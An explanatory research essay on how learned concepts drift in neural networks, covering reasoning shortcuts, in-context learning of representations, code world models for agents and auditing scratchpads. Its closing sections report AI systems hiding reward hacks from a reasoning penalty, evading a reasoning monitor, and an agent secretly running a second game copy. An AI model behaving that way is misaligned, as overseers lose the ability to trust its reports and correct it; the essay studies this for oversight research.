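A more worrying example is a driving rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time it should, so training on the car's actions doesn't penalize the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues tested a system of this kind on real dashcam pictures, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The system scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. When they also trained it on concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Selecting a version by action score alone would therefore favour the one that was worse at predicting concepts.

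The confusion becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the new rule allows the ambulance to keep driving.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built this test with computer-generated traffic scenes in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Under the ambulance rules, the action scores of two neuro-symbolic systems fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and from 0.82 to 0.72. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to shortcuts. An ordinary network's score fell much further, from 0.93 to 0.47, but the network had no written rules to replace, so it could not take the change into account. The score of a system based on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, even though its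 concepts scored worst.

Shortcuts also undermine safety proofs. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when its pedestrian variable is on. If the variable doesn't respond to pedestrians, the car may not stop for them, even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would face this problem wherever a learned network connects the audited model to real sensors.

### When shortcuts disappear

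Shortcuts depend on the rules, the training examples, the training objective and the network's design, and changing any of these can remove some shortcuts. In an example adapted from the 2025 review, a network learns to read digits from just two pairs of pictures, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. It reads each picture separately and may take it for any digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how many readings pass various checks.

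| What training checks | Readings that pass |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, also gets both right, because neither operation depends on order. The comparison rules out these swaps, but the oversight suggests that shortcuts are easy to miss even in a problem with four digits.

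More varied examples can also determine what the concepts mean, without more checks. A pair of fours with the sum 8 would determine the meaning of 4, and therefore of 5. A pair of threes would determine the other two. In general, if the same network reads every item separately, the rule must give a different answer for each value when that value is repeated. Exclusive-or fails this test because it gives 0 for both two 0s and two 1s. Addition gives 0 and 2, so checking the sum of two bits removes the reversal.

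Even then, the answers have to be very accurate. The review reports a theorem that bounds the error in the concepts by roughly the kth root of the error in the answers, where k is the number of items. With two digits, a 1% error in the sums could allow roughly a 10% error in the digits.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two concepts that can be swapped without breaking any rule. Looking for such swaps is a useful first test, but finding none doesn't rule out shortcuts. In the second row of the table, no swap of two digits turns one reading that satisfies the rules into another, yet 14 wrong readings still satisfy them.

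Experiments support this account. In one version of digit addition, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. One system scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. No single remedy worked reliably. Another system's digit score reached 96.2 after they combined labels for some digits with two more training objectives, one that rewarded reconstructing the picture and one that encouraged using the whole range of digits. On a different task, training on sums and products together raised the digit scores of all three systems above 98.

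Real scenes are harder. According to the 2025 review, no remedy tried on the dashcam pictures removes every shortcut. A street scene is difficult to separate into items that a network can read one at a time, and nobody can label every combination of 21 concepts.

Designers can at least identify which concepts are in doubt. One method is to train five to ten networks that all give good answers, using training that encourages them to differ in their concepts. Some might mistake pedestrians for red lights and others might mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all of them classify green lights the same way. People can then label the disputed concepts first. Agreement is weaker evidence about whether a concept is right, because all the networks might have learned the same shortcut.

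All of this assumes that the rules are correct and stay fixed. If a system also learns its rules, it can get the right answers from wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. The review reports that such a system, when given concept labels, may learn accurate concepts without learning the correct rules. A frozen official model avoids this extra difficulty, which is a point in favour of freezing.

### What happens to a goal

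Leakage adds unofficial content to a variable, while a reasoning shortcut replaces the variable's meaning, so the two affect goals differently. In the experiment with the missing coordinate, the two named outputs still tracked their own concepts almost perfectly. A goal to make the first coordinate positive would therefore have kept roughly its intended meaning, and the leak would mainly have given the policy information that its designers thought they had withheld. A reasoning shortcut can reverse the goal even when it gives the policy no extra information.

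Leakage can also damage a goal that rewards a higher value for a concept, not only whether the concept is true. An agent told to make "the patient is well" as close to 1 as possible would be rewarded for any change that raises the value from 0.97 to 0.99, including changes unrelated to health.

The two failures also need different checks. Testing the variable against labelled examples immediately exposes a reversed bit but may miss a leaking one. Comparing how much the reported and true values reveal about the answer can expose the leak but not the reversal. Designers who want to rely on an official variable would need both checks.

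Both failures can occur without the network trying to evade its designers. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, so it doesn't favor the intended meaning of a variable over another that works equally well. The diamond maker's official variables also came to stand for something else, but through a long search for better explanations of its evidence. A classifier's variables can change meaning in an afternoon of training on handwritten digits. Words in a language model's written reasoning can also drift from their usual meanings.

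But most of these systems are classifiers, which don't act on their concepts or experience the results. An agent might discover a reversed bit when its actions had unexpected effects, or it might learn which actions produce the desired reading. The review describes one of the few experiments with agents, in which the agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The rules are the same for the pickaxe and the gem, so the agent can confuse the two and still earn the full reward. The confusion does no harm until the agent gets a new task that involves only one of them. For example, an agent told to fetch the gem would bring the pickaxe.

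## Language models that learn new meanings with their weights fixed

The classifiers' concepts acquired their unintended meanings during training, but a network can also acquire new meanings after its weights are frozen. Its activations depend on its input as well as its weights, so if it keeps an internal state or reads a long text, it can learn a new task or give a familiar word a new meaning. Checking every official variable at the end of training may therefore miss meanings that arise later.

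### Agents that learn in their activations

Two groups demonstrated this a decade ago with small recurrent agents. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained agents on families of related tasks, then froze the weights and tested the agents on new tasks. At each step, a recurrent network computes its internal state from its previous state and its latest input:

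new state = f(old state, observation, last action, last reward)

The weights determine f and how the state leads to an action. Freezing them fixes both rules, but the state keeps changing, so the agent can respond differently to the same observation.

Training encourages the agent to use this. The trainer picks a task at random, such as one of 1,000 mazes, and the agent plays several rounds of it, keeping its state between rounds. The trainer then wipes the state and picks another task. An ordinary learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the rounds. Nobody tells the agent which maze it is in, so it gets more reward if its state records what it has found.

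In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to discover which of two levers pays out 75% of the time and which pays out 25%. The best strategy needs to track only one number, which goes up by 1 after a win on the left lever or a loss on the right, and down by 1 otherwise. Each step up triples the odds that the left lever is better. A count of 1 means a 75% chance, 2 means 90% and 3 means 96%. An agent can hold this count in its activations. Agents trained on such tasks did about as well as a strategy designed to be optimal, though this doesn't show that they kept exactly this count.

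The agents could also learn to give up some immediate reward for information. In a task with eleven levers and five pulls, one lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave 1 or less. The exact amount from the last lever revealed which one gave 5. The trained agent pulled the informative lever first and then the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten levers one by one until it found the best one would earn 11 on average. In another task, the agent chose repeatedly between two photographs it had never seen, one of which always earned a reward. It picked the right one every time from the second choice on.

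Duan and colleagues' agent learned the layout of new mazes. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first round and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again.

Wang and colleagues' agents still learned this way with their weights frozen, but they did no better than chance on the lever tasks when the reward was removed from their input. What an agent learns this way also depends on its training tasks. Agents trained on levers whose odds were linked did worse when the odds were independent. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, places this work in the line of research that led to Adaptive Agent, a much larger system from Google DeepMind.

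### Familiar words in an unfamiliar layout

Language models can do something similar without special training on families of mazes. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave common words new roles and tracked how a model's internal representations of them changed. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. A random walk between neighbouring words produced a list, which they gave to Llama-3.1-8B without showing it the grid. The model had to predict the next word, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

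To see the model's internal layout, Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 words of the walk. They plotted these averages along the two directions in which the averages differed most. The plot did not resemble the grid after a short walk, but after a long one, neighbours on the grid were also neighbours in the plot. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in a later layer, as they were on the ring.

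Park and colleagues also measured the match using all the activations, not just the two plotted directions. If hᵢ is the average activation for word i, the Dirichlet energy is

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over every connected pair of words. Suppose four words form a ring and their activations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If they are in the right order, each connection contributes 1 and the energy is 4. If two adjacent words swap places, two of the connections run along diagonals and contribute 2 each, so the energy is 6. A model could reduce the energy to zero by representing every word identically, but the energy never reached zero in these experiments.

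The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. When another researcher repeated the 4 × 4 experiment, accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Larger grids needed longer walks.

New meanings can take effect while the old ones remain. Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week around a ring, so that Monday might be next to Thursday. The ordinary weekly cycle remained in the two strongest directions of the activations, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, then switched to the new order. An auditor who looked only at the two strongest directions would have found the usual week even when the model's predictions followed the shuffled one.

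### Whether the layout does any work

To test whether the model uses the layout, Park and colleagues shifted the activation for the current word to another word's position in the layout. On the grid, when they shifted it along three directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. They call the causal link strong but incomplete.

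Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model mostly copies. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, a mechanism inside the model called an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. On a random walk, this always gives a valid answer. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Previous-token heads attach a record of the preceding word to each word, and induction heads use these records to find what followed the current word earlier.

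Copying could also produce the layout as a by-product. The preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour, so a word's average activation contains a blend of its neighbours. Arditi started with 16 random lists of numbers, one for each word, and added to each list the average of its neighbours' lists. That single step made the grid appear in the plot. But this account does not fully explain why the model's grid becomes clear only well into the text, since previous-token heads work from the start.

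*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the layout itself by deleting the three directions in the activations that held most of it. The table combines both sets of results.

| What the researcher removed | Probability given to valid next words |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 90% |
| 32 random heads (Arditi) | About 85% |
| The 32 strongest induction heads (Arditi) | About 40% |
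| The 32 strongest previous-token heads (Arditi) | About 30% |
| Three random directions (Ransome) | 89.7% |
| The three layout directions (Ransome) | 69.5% |
| The 32 strongest previous-token heads and the layout directions (Ransome) | 20% |

Guessing would score 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the layout explains a significant part, but not all, of how the copying heads help. However, the layout directions may also carry the records that induction heads use. Deleting those directions would then damage the copying circuit even if the model never used the layout as a map.

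In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model text that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When each made up half the text, the model's activations held both layouts in separate directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended the two. They also found a single direction that distinguished grid contexts from ring contexts. Adding it to the activations in a new ring context moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid, while control directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies and does some inference about the overall structure.

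A robot that had seen "open, shut, open, shut" could predict the alternating door's next state by copying alone, which would be enough for a simple shadow model. A map would be more powerful because it would also help with questions whose answers never appeared in the walk.

### Using the layout for another task

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer such questions. After the walk, the model saw several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The model can't do this by copying, because words two steps apart never follow each other in a walk.

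Four open models did badly, with a best accuracy of roughly 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule. The layout was also less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. The models struggled even to predict the next word when the walk was in a user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply. Lepori and colleagues call the layouts largely "inert", meaning researchers can read them from the activations but the model doesn't use them for the task.

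They also tested four models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models, now more than a year old, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Written reasoning can change a model's representations. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model worked on puzzles whose actions had arbitrary names. As it reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names became more alike, though the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

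In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got models to use the inert layouts. Before the real question, they showed the model up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The words were in different places each time, so the model could not reuse an earlier answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried a few demonstrations that all kept the words in the same places, without success. The varied demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, and they helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

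A probe could recover the layout about equally well with or without the demonstrations, but with them the layout was in different directions in the activations. Deleting the layout harmed predictions more when the model had seen demonstrations, even after allowing for the harm done by deleting random directions. Building a representation and using it therefore seem to be separate steps, and the context can prompt both.

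An inert layout, like a door log that the robot never uses, is not a shadow model. But Matsutani and colleagues' result suggests that an agent can start using such a layout while it is working. A delivery robot run by a language model would accumulate demonstrations by making trips, since each trip gives it a situation, a choice and a result. Testers who found an unused record of the door on the first day could not assume that it would still be unused after the thirtieth trip.

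Language models can also track a hidden condition that nobody has named. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a text task in which the correct responses sometimes reverse. In some runs, the model updated all its responses together after a reversal instead of relearning them one at a time. In those runs, the activations represented the current condition more consistently across items, and interventions suggested that the model was using this representation. An agent needs the same ability to handle the alternating door.

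### Facts left out of training

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that a model can infer a fact omitted from its training data by combining scattered hints, so leaving a concept out of the data may not keep it out of an agent. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One distance narrows a place to a circle on the globe, and a few more fix its position. No training example gave the labelled city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it, so no single example came close to revealing which city it was.

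When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also answer multiple-choice questions about the city's country and typical food without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned simple functions from individual input-output pairs and could then write the functions' definitions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models could report behaviour they had learned in training.

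This learning changed the weights, unlike the learning in Park and colleagues' experiments. Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities that way, although it was not allowed to reason in writing. Early tests with GPT-4 went better, and current models can read far more examples and reason about them at length.

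The experiment also doesn't show that a model can invent a concept. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and only had to connect it to a new label. The diamond maker would have to form the concept of a proton without ever having had a word for it. In the test closest to this, the training data came from a mixture of two functions, with no label for either. The models identified the pair more often than chance, but performed poorly.

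Designers who train an official model on data risk freezing a concept they thought they had excluded. Suppose they delete every mention of the door from the delivery robot's training records but keep the travel times. Trips through the corridor would still take 2 minutes or 10, in a regular pattern, and a network could infer that something there alternates between two conditions. Knowledge that developers remove from a model can also return through its context.

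### An official model in the weights or in a separate module

If the official model is part of the same network as the policy, the value of an official variable depends on three things:

value = f(current observation, context, weights)

Freezing the weights fixes f, but the context can still change what a given value means. Language models often have a direction in their activations that separates statements they treat as factual from those they don't. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that some information switched sides during a conversation. The switches mainly affected the topics under discussion, while general knowledge stayed in place. A goal such as "say only what this direction marks as factual" could therefore permit different statements at the end of a conversation than at the start, even though nobody had changed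 the goal or the weights. An auditor who tested the direction only with general knowledge might miss the change.

Results from checking the variable in one kind of context may not hold in others. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary text, grid walks and tasks taught by example, and concluded that language models don't use a single mechanism for all contexts. Designers would have to test the official variables in the kinds of context the agent will encounter, including very long ones.

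Computing the official variables in a separate module gives a stronger guarantee. If the module uses only the current sensor readings, nothing in the policy's context can alter those variables. The policy can still learn in its own activations, however, so it could still form a shadow model.

The guarantee depends on what enters the module. Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot and reports the door's state in words to a frozen module that estimates travel times. The staff have started writing "open" for a door that will be open on the next trip, and the language model picks up this usage from their messages. When it reports "open" for a door that is shut now, the module predicts 2 minutes for a trip that will take 10. The module works as designed, but the meaning of its input has changed. To avoid this, the module would need its own sensors, and the network that interprets them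 could still have the leaks and shortcuts found in image classifiers.

The module also can't have a long memory of its own. Duan and colleagues' agents had frozen weights and still learned, because their internal state carried over between rounds. A frozen recurrent predictor, like the one in the Doom experiment, could in principle adapt in the same way. But a module with no memory or context can't work out that a familiar concept now looks different, and Ruthenis argues that any lasting set of concepts requires this ability. Designers would have to give up some of that flexibility to keep the meanings of the official variables fixed.

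Learning in activations is temporary. Duan and colleagues' agent lost its knowledge of a maze when they wiped its state, and a language model that starts a new text without the walk goes back to the ordinary meanings of the words. Clearing the delivery robot's context before each trip would stop it from learning that the door alternates, unless it had saved the door's last state in a file.

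## Language-model agents that keep scratchpads and files

An agent's files remain after its context is cleared, so an agent with frozen weights and no lasting internal state can still build up knowledge outside itself. For the alternating door, a file needs to hold only one bit. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) trained agents to store such bits in their surroundings.

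The agent has no memory of its own. At each step it receives an observation and the current values of some external bits, which it can change. In one task, a cart carries loads from a loading station at the right end of a track to an unloading station at the left end. Every position in between looks the same, so a cart without memory can't tell which way to go. One bit is enough. At the unloading station, the cart sets the bit and goes right until it reaches the loading station, where it clears the bit and goes left.

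If the stations are 10 steps apart, a cart with the bit makes each crossing in 10 steps. A cart that picks a direction at random at every step between the stations needs 100 on average. Changing the bit adds no time if the cart can do it while moving. If each change takes a separate step, a round trip takes 22 steps instead of 20.

Training determines what the bit means, so an auditor who found it set would have to watch the cart to learn that it meant "go right". Language-model agents can write much longer notes, in English or in code, and some write complete simulators of their surroundings.

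### A world model written as a program

A large language model can already write code when it meets a new environment, so it can write a program that predicts the effect of each action, compare the predictions with what happens, and revise the program without changing its own weights. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early example built around GPT-4. The agent worked in small grid worlds where it could see everything and each action had one predictable result.

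WorldCoder represents a state as a list of objects. Each object has a name, a position and sometimes other properties, such as whether a door is open or locked. The agent writes two Python functions. The transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The reward function takes a goal in English and returns the reward for a step and whether the agent has reached the goal.

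The program must reproduce every step the agent has recorded so far, including the rewards. It must also be optimistic, meaning that some sequence of actions leads to the goal according to the program. Many programs fit a short record, and the optimism requirement makes the agent choose one under which it can succeed. The agent then tries that sequence of actions and finds out whether the program was right.

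Once the agent has recorded at least 10 actions, it asks GPT-4 to write a program that simulates the environment. If the program gets some recorded steps wrong, the agent shows GPT-4 those steps and asks for a correction. An ordinary planning algorithm, rather than GPT-4, then uses the program's predictions to search several steps ahead for the best action. The agent acts at random 5% of the time to explore.

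Corrections often fail, so the agent needs a rule for choosing which version of the program to work on next. It keeps a probability distribution for each version, representing its belief about the chance that the next correction will be perfect. A version that fits a fraction h of the recorded steps starts with

Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h))

The agent draws a random number from each distribution and works on the version with the highest draw. Suppose one version fits 60% of the steps and another fits 50%. Their distributions start as Beta(4, 3), with mean 0.57, and Beta(3.5, 3.5), with mean 0.5. Each failed correction adds 1 to the second parameter, so after one failure the better version has Beta(4, 4) and the agent is equally likely to pick either version. The agent stops when a version fits everything, or after 50 attempts.

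WorldCoder learned two-box Sokoban in far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning, which took more than a million. Tang and colleagues also tested it on task planning and found it could transfer its knowledge to new environments. Once it has learned a world, it needs at most one call to the language model for a new goal, because only the reward function has to change.

However, WorldCoder would fail at the alternating door if its list of properties left out the last trip. Its transition function returns a single next state for each state and action, but the record would contain the same state and action with a 2-minute result on one day and a 10-minute result on the next. No such function can fit both. The agent can learn any rules, but the people who chose the properties fixed its ontology.

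Before the agent has earned any reward, the optimism requirement forces it to invent a reward function. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an agent told to open a door with a key it has never found might treat touching the key as rewarding. The guess helps the agent explore, and real rewards later correct it. But the agent's own file then contains a version of the goal as well as a model of the world. Designers who gave such an agent a frozen official goal would have to make sure that its planner used the official version.

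### Simulators for board games

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). A language model receives the rules in ordinary language, along with records of some games, and translates the rules into a Python program that simulates the game. A standard game-playing algorithm then uses the program to plan. One such algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and focuses on the promising ones.

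*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that a program of this kind needs. They return the legal moves, the position after a move, whose turn it is, the final payoffs and what each player can see. Games with hidden cards also need a function that takes everything a player has seen and generates a complete history that could have led to it. A planner can call this function repeatedly to get many possible versions of the facts it can't see.

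Lehrach and colleagues argue that a program is easier to verify than a language model's choice of moves, and that it lets the planner look much further ahead. On new games, the program and planner together beat a language model that chose its moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced this result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, then examined the test Lehrach and colleagues had used to decide whether a program was good enough, which checked its predictions on moves from random play. It found that a program can pass this test and still be inadequate for playing well.

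A world model can pass a test on random moves and still get a rare rule wrong. If a rule matters in only one of every 1,000 positions that random play reaches, a test on 500 random moves has about a 61% chance of missing it completely, while a strong opponent may steer the game toward the positions where it matters. Similarly, designers who test an official model on typical trips could freeze it with a mistake that only a capable policy would run into.

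### Games with no rules and no stated goal

In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent has to discover the rules, which Lehrach and colleagues gave to their model. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. There are 25 public games, and the organisers keep others back for official scoring.

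ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The organisers reviewed 160 attempts by the two models and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which an agent correctly noticed what an action did on the screen but fit it into a wrong account of the whole game.

Zeng and colleagues responded with Schema, a set of instructions and tools that makes a language model build its world model in two stages. The language model first decides what the objects, variables and relations are. It then writes a program for how they change, tests the program against the history of play, and uses it to plan. The first stage amounts to choosing an ontology, which WorldCoder's designers did by hand. An agent like this could handle the alternating door by adding a variable for the door's last state. Schema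 scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33% on them in the standard set-up. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the totals somewhat.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of one agent to test whether the simulator caused the improvement. The first only had to describe the game in a text file. The second also had to maintain a simulator and a planner in code. The third received regular prompts to simplify its code, for instance by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had a fixed layout for its code, along with programs that replayed every recorded attempt in the simulator and compared each predicted screen with the real one, cell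 by cell.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and code | With simplification | With checking as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

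The version with checking always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point. In the first four rows, it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Requiring a simulator without checking made three of the four scores worse. A better model or more reasoning usually mattered more than the choice of version. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting and used a slightly improved set-up for the last two rows, so the small differences mean little.

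The text version still had the same access to Python as the others, so it could write and use a short script without saving it. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it finished every level of the public games. Rodionov neither required this version to keep a simulator nor forbade it from doing so, so its scores don't show how much a ban would lower performance.

An agent that checks its simulator against the record can still keep using a false simulator. In one game, the version with checking scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, while the text version scored 90.6. In another run, which a computer failure cut short, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people about 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. A later version added a prompt to consider what the world model might be missing, and the score rose from 74.8 to 82.0, although a faster game program may explain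 part of the increase.

Agents may also find a simulator instead of writing one. In Rodionov's earlier experiments, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves that did not count towards its score. He later blocked this. A copy of the environment is the most accurate shadow model possible, but it gives an auditor nothing to read in the agent's own words.

The latest models have solved the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on held-out games in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. At maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the same kind of set-up. The best agents now routinely learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world while acting in it.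 However, the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most places where a robot might work.

### What an auditor can do with the files

In these experiments, the agent's program was its only explicit world model, and there was no frozen official one. If there had been, the program would have been the easiest kind of shadow model to study. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that people can inspect, replay and verify a world model in code independently of the language model that wrote it.

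Suppose the delivery robot keeps a Python file that predicts whether the door will be open. An auditor could run that file and the frozen model on the same trips and list every disagreement. After a shut door, the frozen model gives a probability of ½ that the door will be open next time, and the file gives 1. The auditor could find this disagreement without already suspecting that the door alternates, whereas someone testing the robot only through its choices would need to suspect it first. The file probably contains a variable with a name like "last_door", from which the designers could learn what their ontology lacks.

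ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. The agent first wrote a file for finding routes, then one for combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth file to check its predictions against the screen. Someone reading the files in order could see which concepts the agent had added and when.

However, a file is evidence only of what the agent could use. Rodionov's controller did not examine how the simulator contributed to each move, so an agent might have maintained an excellent simulator and ignored it. Deleting the file would help show whether the agent relied on it, but an agent that still had the old door reports in its context could soon write it again. The world model may also be in the language model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov could not rule out that its training data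 included some of them.

### When written reasoning does the work

A shadow model can also be in a scratchpad, where it is harder to tell what the agent relies on. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in sequence before it has to write something down. It can then continue from the written result. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than this limit therefore has to go through the text, unless the model has memorised the answer or found a shorter way to calculate it.

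When a question is too hard for the model to answer in its activations alone, the model does part of the computation in its written reasoning. For an easier question, it can reach the answer in its activations, and it might have made the same choice without the text.

Handling the alternating door takes a single step ("shut last time, so try the corridor"), which a language model could take without writing anything, as long as the last door report was still in its context. Predicting where a patrol will be after 30 moves, when each move depends on the one before, is much more likely to need writing or code. Designers who read the scratchpad are therefore more likely to catch a complicated shadow model than a simple one.

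Editing the text can show whether it affects what the agent does in a particular case. If somebody changes "shut" to "open" in the robot's scratchpad and the robot switches to the detour, the robot was relying on the text. If it still takes the corridor, it may have got the door's state from elsewhere in its context, or the text may never have influenced its route.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that visible notes can leave out a great deal. ARC Prize tested the model in two set-ups. In the standard one, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, which anyone could read. The other set-up kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarised long conversations.

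| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden reasoning and summaries kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An auditor with only the notes would have missed whatever accounted for the difference. It isn't clear how much of that was hidden reasoning. The gap is over 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there was presumably little reasoning to keep, so the summaries and the rest of the conversation probably account for much of it. An earlier comparison has the same ambiguity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the set-up discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older context.

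Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's tests of its Argon model as showing that people can read the model's reasoning by default. Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This is what one would expect if the model has to write out its computation to solve hard tasks. It also means that monitoring gives the least protection on easy tasks, and more tasks become easy as models improve.

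### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can change how much a scratchpad reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run played no part in any production model, including Argon. These details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

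During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A designer who watched only for those terms would have mistakenly thought that the penalty was working.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model's language changed far more than its behaviour. It still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, but presumably in fewer or milder words.

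In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from whatever applied the penalty, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, probably because a hack was more likely to escape the penalty if the model didn't mention it. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

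The run concerned shortcuts, but designers could easily make the same mistake with world models. If they penalised a robot for writing about doors that alternate, training would favour any policy that used the pattern without writing about it.

### Familiar words with shifted meanings

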